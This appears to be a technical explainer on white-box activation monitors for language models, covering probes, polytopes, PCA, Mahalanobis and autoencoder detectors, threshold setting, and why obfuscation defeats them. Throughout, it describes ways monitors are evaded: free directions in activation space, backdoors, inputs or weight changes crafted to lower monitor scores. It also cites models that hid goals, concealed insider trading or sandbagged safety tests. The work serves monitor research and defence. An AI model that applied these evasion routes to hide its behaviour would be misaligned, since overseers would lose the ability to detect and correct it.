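# White-box monitors for language models: why obfuscation defeats them and how they can be defended

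## What white-box monitors read and what obfuscation means

A white-box monitor is a detector that reads a language model's internal state, meaning the numbers the model computes while it processes text. It outputs a score for some property, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is dishonest. A black-box monitor reads only the text. Both serve the same purpose. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), monitoring lets people detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, and an alarm can trigger an automated safeguard or a human review. AISI adds that many of the techniques are new and that nobody understands their limits well. One of those limits is obfuscation, in which the unwanted behaviour continues but the internal state no longer triggers the monitor.

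Monitoring a model's internals is useful because its text can leave out important information. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI, 2025) describes a model that the research nonprofit trained to use the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and to deny having any hidden goal. When questioned, the model kept denying the goal and revealed it only when the questioner supplied a password. A monitor that sees only the denials has no evidence of the goal, because an honest model would write much the same.

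*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) states a limit to this argument as a small theorem. Once the weights are fixed, the input text fully determines a model's internal state, so that state holds no information that the text and the weights together lack. A white-box monitor's advantage is that it can use the processing the model has already done, which a small text classifier might need far more data or computing power to reproduce. In FAR.AI's example, the secret is in the weights, and a text-only monitor has no access to their effect on the computation.

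### From tokens to activations

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next as a running sum. Each token's vector passes through a stack of blocks, and each block contains an attention layer followed by a small neural network called an MLP, which processes every token separately. Both layers read the vector, compute something from it and add the result back in:

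new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is called the residual stream. At each layer, it equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final step converts it into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. It may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

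Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer has several heads, and for each token, a head assigns weights that add up to one across that token and the ones before it. These weights are the attention pattern. In "the server that the tester scanned crashed", a head might put most of the weight for "crashed" on "server". The head then uses the weights to average what it reads from those positions and writes the result into the current token's stream, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. The last token's activation can therefore carry a lot of information about the rest of the prompt, and some monitors read only that activation. A monitor can also take the attention patterns as input.

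Elhage and colleagues point out two further properties of the stream. Information stays in it until a later layer removes it, so a monitor at a middle layer can detect something an early layer computed. The axes of the space also have no fixed meaning. If one rotated the whole space and adjusted every weight matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, but a detector fitted to the old axes would produce meaningless output.

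### Where a monitor attaches

Developers of probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, have to choose which tokens and layers to read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read only the prompt, at a single layer near the middle of the model. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reads the whole exchange, including the response, and concatenates the activations from every layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

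Reading the prompt leaves time to intervene before the model writes anything. But a monitor that judges only the request is little use against dishonesty, since an innocent request can get a false answer. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied software agents that misreport their own work to users, so its monitor read the tokens the agent wrote. It replayed finished transcripts through a second, open-weight model and probed that model's activations instead of the agent's own. Agents can also be monitored partway through a task. Gao attached a monitor just after an agent had received a tool result containing planted instructions and just before its next action.

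Reading activations takes little extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. In Gao's measurements, capturing one layer added no detectable delay to a single request and slowed a batch of eight by 0.067%. That figure excludes the time the detector takes to process the activations.

### One exchange, from activation to alarm

Suppose a user asks an assistant for code to break into a company's payroll system, and the developer has attached a prompt-side probe of the kind Kramár and colleagues describe. The prompt is 30 tokens long, so the chosen layer produces 30 activations as the model processes it. The probe combines these into a single number and maps that number to a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, it combines them by taking a weighted sum of each activation's entries and averaging the 30 sums. Suppose the score is 0.83. The developer has already set a threshold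 of 0.70, so the monitor raises an alarm and the system runs a mitigation, such as a refusal or a second check.

If the user had asked how to protect the same payroll system, the score might have been 0.55, and the answer would have gone ahead, or it might have been 0.72, and the answer would have been blocked. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful cyber prompts closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones, which makes it hard to catch the harmful prompts without also blocking defensive ones.

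A probe's threshold has to be chosen separately from its training. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms on separate labelled examples, with false alarms on unrelated traffic counting most. *Constitutional Classifiers++* instead sets the threshold so that its systems refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use.

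### Why a high AUROC does not settle the threshold

A threshold's recall is the share of harmful cases that score above it, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but never increase them, so researchers often fix the false-positive rate at a level an operator could tolerate, such as 1%, and report recall at that level.

The most common summary number leaves the threshold out altogether. AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

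AUROC = P(harmful score > harmless score) + ½ P(the two are equal)

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In an invented example, two monitors each score four harmful and ten harmless prompts and raise an alarm for any score above the threshold.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.30 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.95, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 |
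| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall with no false alarms | 0% | 75% |
| Recall with one false alarm in ten | 100% | 75% |

Four harmful and ten harmless prompts make 40 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. With Monitor A, each harmful prompt outscores nine of the ten harmless ones, so the harmful prompt scores higher in 36 pairs. With Monitor B, three harmful prompts outscore all ten harmless ones and the fourth outscores six, which also makes 36 pairs. If an operator can tolerate no false alarms, Monitor A catches none of the harmful prompts, because a harmless prompt has the highest score, while Monitor B catches three of the four.

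Real monitors show gaps just as wide. Zhang and colleagues' probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other agent runs. It caught all 37 deceptive runs at a 5% false-positive rate, but 56.8% at 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. Even the 5% result somewhat overstates the monitor's performance, because the false-positive rate applies to single turns and the recall to whole runs. If false alarms occurred independently, a 5% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 56% of harmless runs of 16 turns, the benchmark's average length.

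The way false alarms compound over repeated checks is central to Gao's criticism of how researchers evaluate monitors. A 5% false alarm rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks, and 64% over twenty. In one of Gao's tests, on tasks where planted instructions tried to hijack an agent, a probe had an AUROC of 0.922 across single attempts. But when the threshold was set to allow false alarms on 5% of whole tasks, each with ten attempts, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks that contained a successful hijack. Another probe in the same test, with a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms, gave 18.7% on new tasks.

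Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of harmless data. If a developer places the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases, the chance that the true false-positive rate still exceeds 5% is at most 0.95 to the power *m*. Gao calculates that getting that chance down to 5% takes 59 cases. For a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same formula gives about 3,000. One of Gao's four test settings had 23 usable harmless cases, too few even for a 10% target, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

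AUROC is still a fair measure of whether the activations contain a signal at all. But it can hide losses in performance at the operating point, as it does when developers move a probe from one language model to another. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that recall at a 10% false-positive rate ranked the probes in the same order as AUROC but showed larger losses from the move. On one dataset of harmful content, recall fell from 82.0% to 55.4%.

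### Obfuscation and its three sources

Obfuscation occurs when the unwanted behaviour is present but the monitor's score is low because an attack or further training has shifted the activations to where the monitor no longer responds. This differs from an ordinary miss, which happens with any monitor whose scores for harmful and harmless cases overlap. Both conditions in the definition need checking. A score can also fall because the model has stopped misbehaving, in which case the monitor is correct. Distinguishing this from obfuscation requires evidence of the behaviour from a source other than the monitor, such as a record of what an agent did.

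Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that obfuscation can defeat several kinds of white-box monitor, including probes and detectors of unusual activations. But on a complex task, writing database code, evading the monitor lowered the model's performance.

Obfuscation is possible because many internal states can lead to the same output. The rotated model above is the extreme case. An activation depends on the input and the weights, so if the monitor stays the same, its score can fall only if the input or the weights change. Someone may craft the input or deliberately alter the weights, or the weights may shift as a side effect of ordinary training. The defender has different options in each case.

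When attackers craft inputs to evade a monitor, the developer controls nearly everything except the text of those inputs. The developer chooses the model's weights, the layers the monitor reads, the threshold and the response to an alarm, and can also keep the monitor's details private and retrain it on new kinds of attack. However, an attacker may lose very little when an attempt fails.

The defender is in a weaker position when an attacker has altered the model's weights. Someone with access to the training process or its data may have added a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A company could download a model with a backdoor without knowing it. The company still chooses the monitor and the harmless data to calibrate it on, and may have an older copy of the model for comparison. But fitting a probe requires examples of the bad behaviour,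 which are hard to collect without knowing the trigger. This is one reason to use anomaly detectors, which developers fit on normal activations alone.

Ordinary training can weaken a monitor even when nobody intends it to. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open-weight models, froze the probes, updated the models in twelve routine ways and tested the probes again, for 2,520 combinations in all. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the originals stay fixed, caused a drop that large in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model was already quantized. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes for refusal least. AUROC again understated the loss. Across all the updates,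 the median harmfulness probe lost 0.024 of AUROC but ten percentage points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate. In a smaller check, probes that read the response lost more than probes that read the prompt.

The signal had mostly moved rather than vanished. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median 98% of the lost performance in the 42 cases Duan checked. Another repair worked without new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and left the probe unchanged. Duan counts a case as fixed if it recovers half the lost AUROC, which is a fairly low bar, and all 111 stale cases in the repair test met it. The harmfulness and personal-information probes returned to roughly their original level.

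A developer who trains the model is in the most favourable of the three positions, because they have the old and new versions of the model and the training data, and can refit the monitor whenever the weights change. Reinforcement learning complicates this, because the model may learn partly from the probe's score. Duan's repair depends on the developer's advantages, since it needs the old model as a reference, and it worked on shifts that nobody had designed to defeat the monitor. A map fitted on ordinary prompts gives little assurance about a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in those prompts.

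## What each kind of detector measures and what it cannot see

A white-box monitor reduces thousands of activation values to one score, so many different activations get the same score. The detector's formula and training data determine which activations share a score. A probe's training data include labelled examples of harm, while an anomaly detector is trained only on harmless text.

### Linear probes and the directions they leave free

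A linear probe scores an activation h with a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant b:

z(h) = w · h + b

Here w is the list of weights, and w · h is the weighted sum. A positive score usually indicates harm. To train a probe for harmfulness, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of model answers with safety labels. Every token takes the label of its whole answer. Training then looks for the w and b that make this loss small on average:

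loss = max(0, 1 − y z(h)), with y = +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless

The loss is zero once a score is on the correct side by at least 1.

One weighted sum of a model's activations can be enough to detect a concept because models often represent concepts as directions in activation space. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) tested this with positive and negative emotions and found that linear probes generalised better to emotions absent from their training data when the model's activations had more than about 2,000 entries.

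The same simplicity produces the blind spot. Take a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, and rotate the axes so that the first one points along w. Call the new coordinates a₁ to a₄₀₉₆. The probe's formula becomes

z = ‖w‖ a₁ + b

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The other 4,095 coordinates have dropped out, so they can take any value without changing the score. Even a₁ is limited on one side only, since the probe raises no alarm however low it goes.

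In two dimensions, for example, let w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0. The activation (1, 2) scores 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Moving it ten units perpendicular to w, in the direction (0.8, −0.6), gives (9, −4), which also scores 5.4 − 3.2 = 2.2.

Averaging linear scores over tokens lets the activations vary even more without changing the result. At this size, the 30-token payroll prompt produces 122,880 activation values, and fixing the average of its 30 scores places only one constraint on them.

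High dimension also makes it less certain which w a developer will get. In D dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of D + 1 points unless the points are specially arranged, so a probe of this size could fit random labels on 4,097 examples. Teo and colleagues give a related bound, in which the capacity of linear classifiers to fit noise grows with the square root of D/N for N examples. With fewer examples than dimensions, many probes separate the training data perfectly but can classify new data differently.

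### When a free direction matters

Most of the 4,095 free directions are probably no use for hiding anything, because the layers after the monitor must still produce the harmful behaviour from the activation.

For small movements, this condition can be written down. Suppose that moving the activation by δ changes the model's tendency towards the harmful behaviour by g · δ, where g depends on the later layers. The same movement changes the probe's score by w · δ. Obfuscation needs a movement that lowers the score without weakening the behaviour:

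w · δ < 0 and g · δ ≥ 0

If g points in exactly the same direction as w, any movement that lowers the score also weakens the behaviour. Otherwise, some movement lowers the score without weakening the behaviour. For example, with w = (1, 0) and g = (0.8, 0.6), the movement (−3, 4) lowers the score by 3 and changes the behaviour by −2.4 + 2.4 = 0.

Training a probe on labels does not ensure that it matches g exactly. Training finds a direction that separates the examples, but the later layers may use a different direction that is correlated with it. A developer can test whether the later layers use the probe's direction by shifting activations along it and seeing whether the output changes.

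But the calculation shows only that a suitable movement exists mathematically. Some input or change to the weights would have to produce it, and the approximation fails for large movements. Bailey and colleagues found that evasion lowered performance on database code, which suggests that usable free directions can be scarce when the task is demanding. So 4,095 is an upper limit on the number of directions available for obfuscation, and the usable number is probably much lower.

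### Several probes and the polytope they form

An obvious response is to add probes. With K of them at the same layer, the monitor raises an alarm if any one fires:

alarm if max over k of (wₖ · h + bₖ) > 0

Each probe divides the space along a flat boundary into two half-spaces and flags activations that fall in one of them. An activation passes only if it lies in the unflagged half-space of all K probes. The overlap of these unflagged half-spaces is a flat-sided region called a polytope. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduced this design for language models under the name Safety Polytope. Its version first transforms the activation with a learned layer meant to separate different safety concepts.

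The labels are safe or unsafe, as for a single probe. The loss requires a safe example to satisfy all K constraints with some margin, but it assigns an unsafe example to one constraint and requires it to violate only that one. Chen and colleagues found that individual constraints came to specialise in different kinds of harm, although the labels did not distinguish between kinds.

Sixteen linear probes leave at least 4,080 of the 4,096 directions free, and more if some probes duplicate others. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate polytope for each of BeaverTails' 14 harm categories. In categories such as discrimination and violence, each unsafe example violated more constraints as constraints were added, but accuracy stayed flat. The added constraints mostly repeated existing directions.

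Uehara and colleagues then replaced the first layer with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active. The best number of constraints was now two in 12 of the 14 categories on the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, but they had no results from randomly started constraints on that model for comparison. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, where they had such results, reducing the number of randomly started constraints from five to two lowered accuracy in the worst-hit category from 93.1% to 83.3%. It is also unclear whether one constraint would have been enough, because the random-start search began at two and the score used to choose the number in the new method requires at least two clusters.

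Polytopes also miss some harmful activations no matter how many linear probes they use, because they are convex. If a polytope contains two points, it also contains the straight line between them. If harmless activations sit at −1 and +1 along some direction, and harmful ones sit between them at 0, any polytope that accepts both harmless groups must also accept the harmful one.

Uehara and colleagues also tried cones, which enclose the unsafe region and pass everything outside it. A cone can fit a tight cluster of known harms more closely than a half-space can, but in principle it leaves a larger area unmonitored, since an unsafe activation only has to lie outside the cones to be missed. They tested on ordinary BeaverTails examples and left deliberate attacks to later work.

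### Non-linear probes

A non-linear probe transforms the activation before taking the weighted sum. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the transformation is

φ(h) = ReLU(Eh + e), and z(h) = w · φ(h) + b

where E and e are learned and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The training examples and labels can stay the same. During fitting, a penalty keeps most of the transformed features at or near zero.

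This is enough to handle the harmful group at 0 between harmless groups at −1 and +1. Using the features ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), let

z(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The harmful group scores 0.5 and both harmless groups score −0.5.

A curved boundary still leaves free directions. The output is one number, so the activations that share a score typically form a curved surface with 4,095 dimensions. At any point on it, a small step tangent to the surface leaves the score almost unchanged. There can also be regions where every ReLU outputs zero and the score is constant in all 4,096 directions.

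The evidence is mixed on whether the extra flexibility improves accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared their polytope with a small neural network with about as many parameters. The network reached 97.28% test accuracy on Llama 2 7B, against 91.24% for the polytope, and also beat the polytope on two other models. A version of the network with five more layers averaged 91.08% on Llama 2 and varied much more between runs.

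All these probes depend on their labels. If the training data contain no examples of some kind of harm, the loss does not train the probe to detect it, and the probe will respond only if that harm happens to resemble the ones it was trained on.

### Weak signal, few samples and curvature

A probe can also fail when nobody is hiding anything. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) presents a theory of such failures for probes that detect demographic information, such as whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. In its model, a share α of the texts contains a marker of the group, and the rest are neutral. The marked texts form two bell-shaped clusters whose centres are s standard deviations apart, and the neutral texts lie midway between them.

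The best possible AUROC then follows from its definition as a comparison of random pairs. Let Φ(x) be the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Texts in the pair | Share of pairs | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Both marked | α² | Φ(s/√2) |
| One marked | 2α(1 − α) | Φ(s/(2√2)) |
| Neither marked | (1 − α)² | ½ |

The maximum AUROC is the sum of each share multiplied by its chance. If the clusters are so far apart that both Φ terms are practically 1, this sum simplifies to ½ + α(2 − α)/2, which is 0.755 for α = 0.3.

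Hai and Li checked this on six open-weight models and four attributes: gender, race, religion and age. When every text carried a marker, all 24 combinations of model and attribute gave an AUROC of 1.000. When 30% of 300 texts carried one, AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The models were the same in both tests, so a perfect score on fully marked examples is weak evidence of good performance on ordinary text.

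Probes for harm have a similar problem when every token of a harmful answer is labelled harmful, because many of those tokens may carry no sign of harm. The formula changes because harmless text has no opposite marker. If 30% of the tokens in harmful answers stood out perfectly and the rest looked like harmless ones, a random token from a harmful answer would score higher than a random token from a harmless one with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.65. This is pessimistic because attention can spread information about the harmful content to later tokens.

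The number of test examples also limits detection, because with too few, an auditor can't distinguish a weak probe from guessing. For weak signals, Hai and Li find that the smallest detectable share of marked texts is proportional to 1/(s√n), where n is the number of test examples, so halving that share takes four times as many examples. Wider separation between clusters helps only up to a point. With 300 examples, even an ideal probe needs markers in about 5% to 6% of texts to have a 50% chance of a significant result. In simulations, trained probes needed a share 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical minimum. A null result is therefore very weak evidence against markers that appear in a smaller share of texts.

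Curvature limits linear probes because they measure straight-line distance. If activations lie on a sphere of radius R, two groups can be far apart along the surface but never more than 2R apart in a straight line. Hai and Li show that this caps a linear probe's AUROC at roughly Φ(√2 R/σ), where σ is the spread within each group along the line between them. When R equals σ, the cap is about 0.92.

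In Hai and Li's simulations, a non-linear probe did no better here than a linear one, even though it can follow the surface. Even a detector given the exact shape of the sphere scored only 0.934 in one test, against 0.933 for the linear probe, because the noise had blurred the positions along the surface. The limit from neutral texts also applies to non-linear probes, since no classifier can exceed it under the model's assumptions.

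Non-linear probes did even worse on real activations. Across 72 settings with 300 examples each, switching from a linear probe lowered AUROC by a median of 0.068 for a kernel method and 0.015 for a small neural network. The network improved AUROC by more than 0.005 in only four settings, and the kernel method did so in none. Chen and colleagues' neural network did beat their polytope, but that polytope already had a non-linear first layer, so the two findings do not really conflict. Hai and Li's conclusion applies to small audits, where a flexible probe loses more accuracy by fitting noise than it gains from its curved boundary. It may not hold for a developer with many thousands of labelled examples.

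### Distance in the top principal components

To fit an anomaly detector, a developer runs benign text through the model, records the activations and describes their distribution. One way to describe it is with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the benign activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, include a detector of this kind in SafetyNet, a combination of four anomaly detectors. It keeps the top k components and measures the distance from the benign mean μ within them:

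distance = √(y₁² + … + yₖ²), where yᵢ = vᵢ · (h − μ)

Here vᵢ is the i-th component, a direction of length 1. Everything outside the top k components is ignored.

Another PCA detector rebuilds the activation from its top k components and uses the reconstruction error as the score. It measures only what the first detector leaves out, so it misses changes within the top k components, which the first detector can see.

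A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the benign data have mean 0, variance 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.9, so the points form a long, narrow cloud along the diagonal. The first principal component is (1, 1)/√2, with variance 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the second is (1, −1)/√2, with variance 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Suppose each PCA detector keeps one component.

| Point | Distance along the first component | PCA reconstruction error | Mahalanobis distance |
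|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 1.03 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 4.47 |
| (10, 10) | 14.14 | 0 | 10.26 |

The point (1, −1) is clearly odd because its two coordinates almost always move together in the benign data, even though each is only one standard deviation from its mean. Its distance along the first component is 0, the most normal score possible, but its reconstruction error is 1, against a benign average of 0.05. The point (10, 10) is far outside the benign cloud and has a large distance along the first component, but its reconstruction error is 0.

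*Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) proposes keeping the components with the least variance, on the grounds that defects in images are often subtle. A detector using only those components would catch (1, −1) but miss (10, 10).

### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance, the last column of the table, uses every component and divides each squared distance by the benign variance in that direction:

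D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + …

Σ is the benign covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together, and λᵢ is the variance along component i. The point (1, −1) lies at 0 on the first component and √2 on the second, so D² = 0/1.9 + 2/0.1 = 20, and D is about 4.47. If the benign data are normally distributed, only about one benign point in 22,000 is at least that far out. For (1, 1), D² = 2/1.9 and D is about 1.03, and more than half of the benign points are farther out.

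Dividing by the variance gives a lot of weight to directions in which benign data vary little. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that these directions contributed most to anomaly detection in an image classifier. They trained a network on ten kinds of object and tested whether its activations could be used to flag photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. The nine highest-variance components gave an AUROC of 0.881, and the other 503 gave 0.941. The top nine were better for recognising the objects, with 94.1% accuracy, as high as all 512 together, compared with 20.5% for the other 503.

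This matters for the free-direction argument because Mahalanobis distance covers directions that a probe leaves free, including many that the final step of the network hardly uses. An alarm may therefore be unrelated to what the model is about to do. That image classifier made little use of its low-variance directions, but language models may differ.

Covering every direction also dilutes the signal. If benign activations are normally distributed in 4,096 dimensions, D² averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of about 90. Suppose harmful cases differ from benign ones by 4.47 standard deviations in a single direction. A shift of that size was easy to detect in two dimensions, but here it adds only 20 to D², giving an AUROC of about 0.56. A linear probe along that direction would exceed 0.999. Mahalanobis distance works well when an anomaly shows up in many directions at once, or very strongly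 in a few.

Estimating Σ also takes a lot of data. For 4,096 entries, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct values, and the ordinary estimate cannot be inverted with 4,096 or fewer examples. Hai and Li had a related problem when they estimated the Mahalanobis distance between two groups totaling 300 examples, in 768 dimensions. The true distance was zero, but the simple estimate was 3.24. Estimating from separate halves of the data reduced the estimate to 0.50.

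The formula also summarises the benign data by its mean and covariance, which misdescribe data with a hole in the middle. Suppose benign activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Their mean is the centre, each coordinate has variance ½, and the correlation is zero. Every benign point then has a Mahalanobis distance of √2, while the centre has a distance of 0. The detector rates the centre as more normal than any benign point, although no benign activation is near it.

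### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

An autoencoder can learn shapes like the circle. It consists of two neural networks, an encoder that compresses the activation into a shorter code and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from the code. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, averaged over the n entries:

error = (1/n) × the sum over j of (hⱼ − ĥⱼ)², where ĥ = decoder(encoder(h))

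The developer trains both networks to make this error small on benign activations and hopes it will be larger on everything else. If the autoencoder has learned the circle, its decoder produces only points on the circle. It rebuilds benign points exactly, but it rebuilds the centre as a point at distance 1. This gives an error of ½, so the detector flags the centre.

The detector's performance depends heavily on the size of the code. In this example, a code of two numbers could copy the input, so the detector would flag nothing. A code of one number prevents copying, but no continuous encoder can map a circle to a line without giving two points the same code, so reconstruction will be poor for some points on the circle.

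A deeper weakness is that training does not force the error to be large away from the benign data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves this for PCA and for autoencoders without non-linear layers, which learn the same flat surface as PCA. These models reconstruct any point on that surface exactly, so its error is zero however far it lies from the data, as with the point (10, 10) in the table.

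ReLU networks can have the same problem. Beyond the edge of the training data, the ReLUs may stop switching on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one from there outwards. Smoother activation functions such as the sigmoid reduce this problem, but Bouman and Heskes found that networks using them can still have a low-error region between two clusters of benign data.

Realistic networks showed the same failure. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and found an image that resembled none of them but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training digit was 8.47. The failure appeared only in some runs, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and it sometimes came and went during training. A developer with only benign data cannot easily tell a sound autoencoder from a faulty one, so Bouman and Heskes recommend searching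 for such low-error points before relying on the detector.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds randomness to the code. For each activation, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance, and the decoder works from a random draw with those values. Training on benign activations minimises

reconstruction error + β × KL(code distribution, standard normal)

The KL term measures how far the code's distribution is from a standard bell curve. Penalizing this distance tends to spread the codes smoothly over a shared region instead of leaving them at isolated points. Chaudhary and Barez set β to 0.1 and use the reconstruction error as the score, as with the ordinary autoencoder.

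The smoothing may make the detector less sensitive to small disturbances, but it doesn't guarantee a high error far from the data. It could also make inputs that fall between benign clusters harder to detect, since the decoder learns to produce plausible outputs from the codes in between. Bouman and Heskes cite earlier work in which VAEs completely missed some unfamiliar inputs.

### Harm inside the benign distribution

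All three anomaly detectors measure how unusual an activation is compared with benign ones, so they can miss harmful behavior that produces ordinary activations. In the table, the point (1, 1) looks normal by every measure. If a backdoor produced activations there, none of the three detectors would flag them, and neither would any other detector that scored only how rare a point is among the benign data.

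Labels can help in such a case. Suppose benign scores along some direction follow a standard normal distribution, and harmful scores cluster tightly around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.01. An anomaly detector set to a 1% false-positive rate flags values beyond about ±2.58, so it misses the harmful cases, which are closer to the benign mean than 62% of benign cases are. A non-linear probe trained on examples of this harm could flag only values between 0.47 and 0.53, catching nearly all the harmful cases with a false-positive rate of about 2%. The probe can do this because it uses how common a value is among harmful cases as well as how rare it is among benign ones. Labels would not help if harmful and benign activations had exactly the same distribution.

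A particular detector can give nearly the same score to real backdoors and normal cases. On one benchmark, Chaudhary and Barez measured an average reconstruction error of 0.400 for harmful cases and 0.391 for normal ones.

The choice of benign data can partly remedy this. A company that uses a model only for payroll questions could fit the detector on those questions alone. A request for attack code would then stand out more than it would against general chat, but harmless questions about other topics would stand out too.

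## Whether a probe reads the concept or the words around it

Many directions can separate a probe's training examples, and some may encode cues that accompany the behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. If every dishonest example includes an instruction to lie and no honest example does, a probe can classify them all correctly by detecting the instruction. It may then miss a lie that nobody asked for, giving the operator a low score for a harmful case even without an attacker or any attempt to hide the lie.

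### How a cue takes over a probe

An invented activation with two coordinates shows why training favours the cue. The first coordinate records an instruction to lie and averages 3 in dishonest cases and −3 in honest ones. The second records the dishonesty itself and averages 1 and −1. Both have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The linear probe that best separates these cases is

z = 3 × cue + 1 × dishonesty

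Its AUROC depends on whether the cue still accompanies the lies:

| Test data | Probe above | Probe using dishonesty alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cue accompanies dishonesty, as in training | above 0.999 | 0.92 |
| No cue in any case | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Cue accompanies honesty | below 0.001 | 0.92 |

A developer who picks the probe that scores best on held-out training data will pick the worse probe, because when the cue is absent, that probe's first coordinate adds only noise, weighted three times as heavily as the real signal.

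*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of failure in probes for harmful requests. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from their training datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly. When GPT-4o also reworded the prompts to break the original sentence pattern, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Alarming words also caused errors, with the probes flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained them, such as how to kill a Python process.

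The same probes missed real harm in unfamiliar datasets. One probe on Gemma-3-27b was 99.4% accurate on its own data but caught none of the harmful prompts in the HarmBench benchmark, probably because its harmful training examples were questions and its harmless ones were instructions, and HarmBench's prompts resemble instructions. Wang and colleagues also showed that a classifier that only counts words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the original datasets. The probes could therefore have scored well on those datasets by using the same words, though this doesn't prove that they did.

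*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious intent. Removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. These probes therefore ranked most pairs backwards, as in the last row of the table.

### Lies on instruction

Deception probes are especially at risk of detecting an instruction to lie rather than deception itself, because the easiest way to collect lies is to instruct a model to lie. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to distinguish between identical factual statements that differed only in whether the attached instruction was to be honest or deceptive. Their probes still reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and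 Irving (2026) later found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

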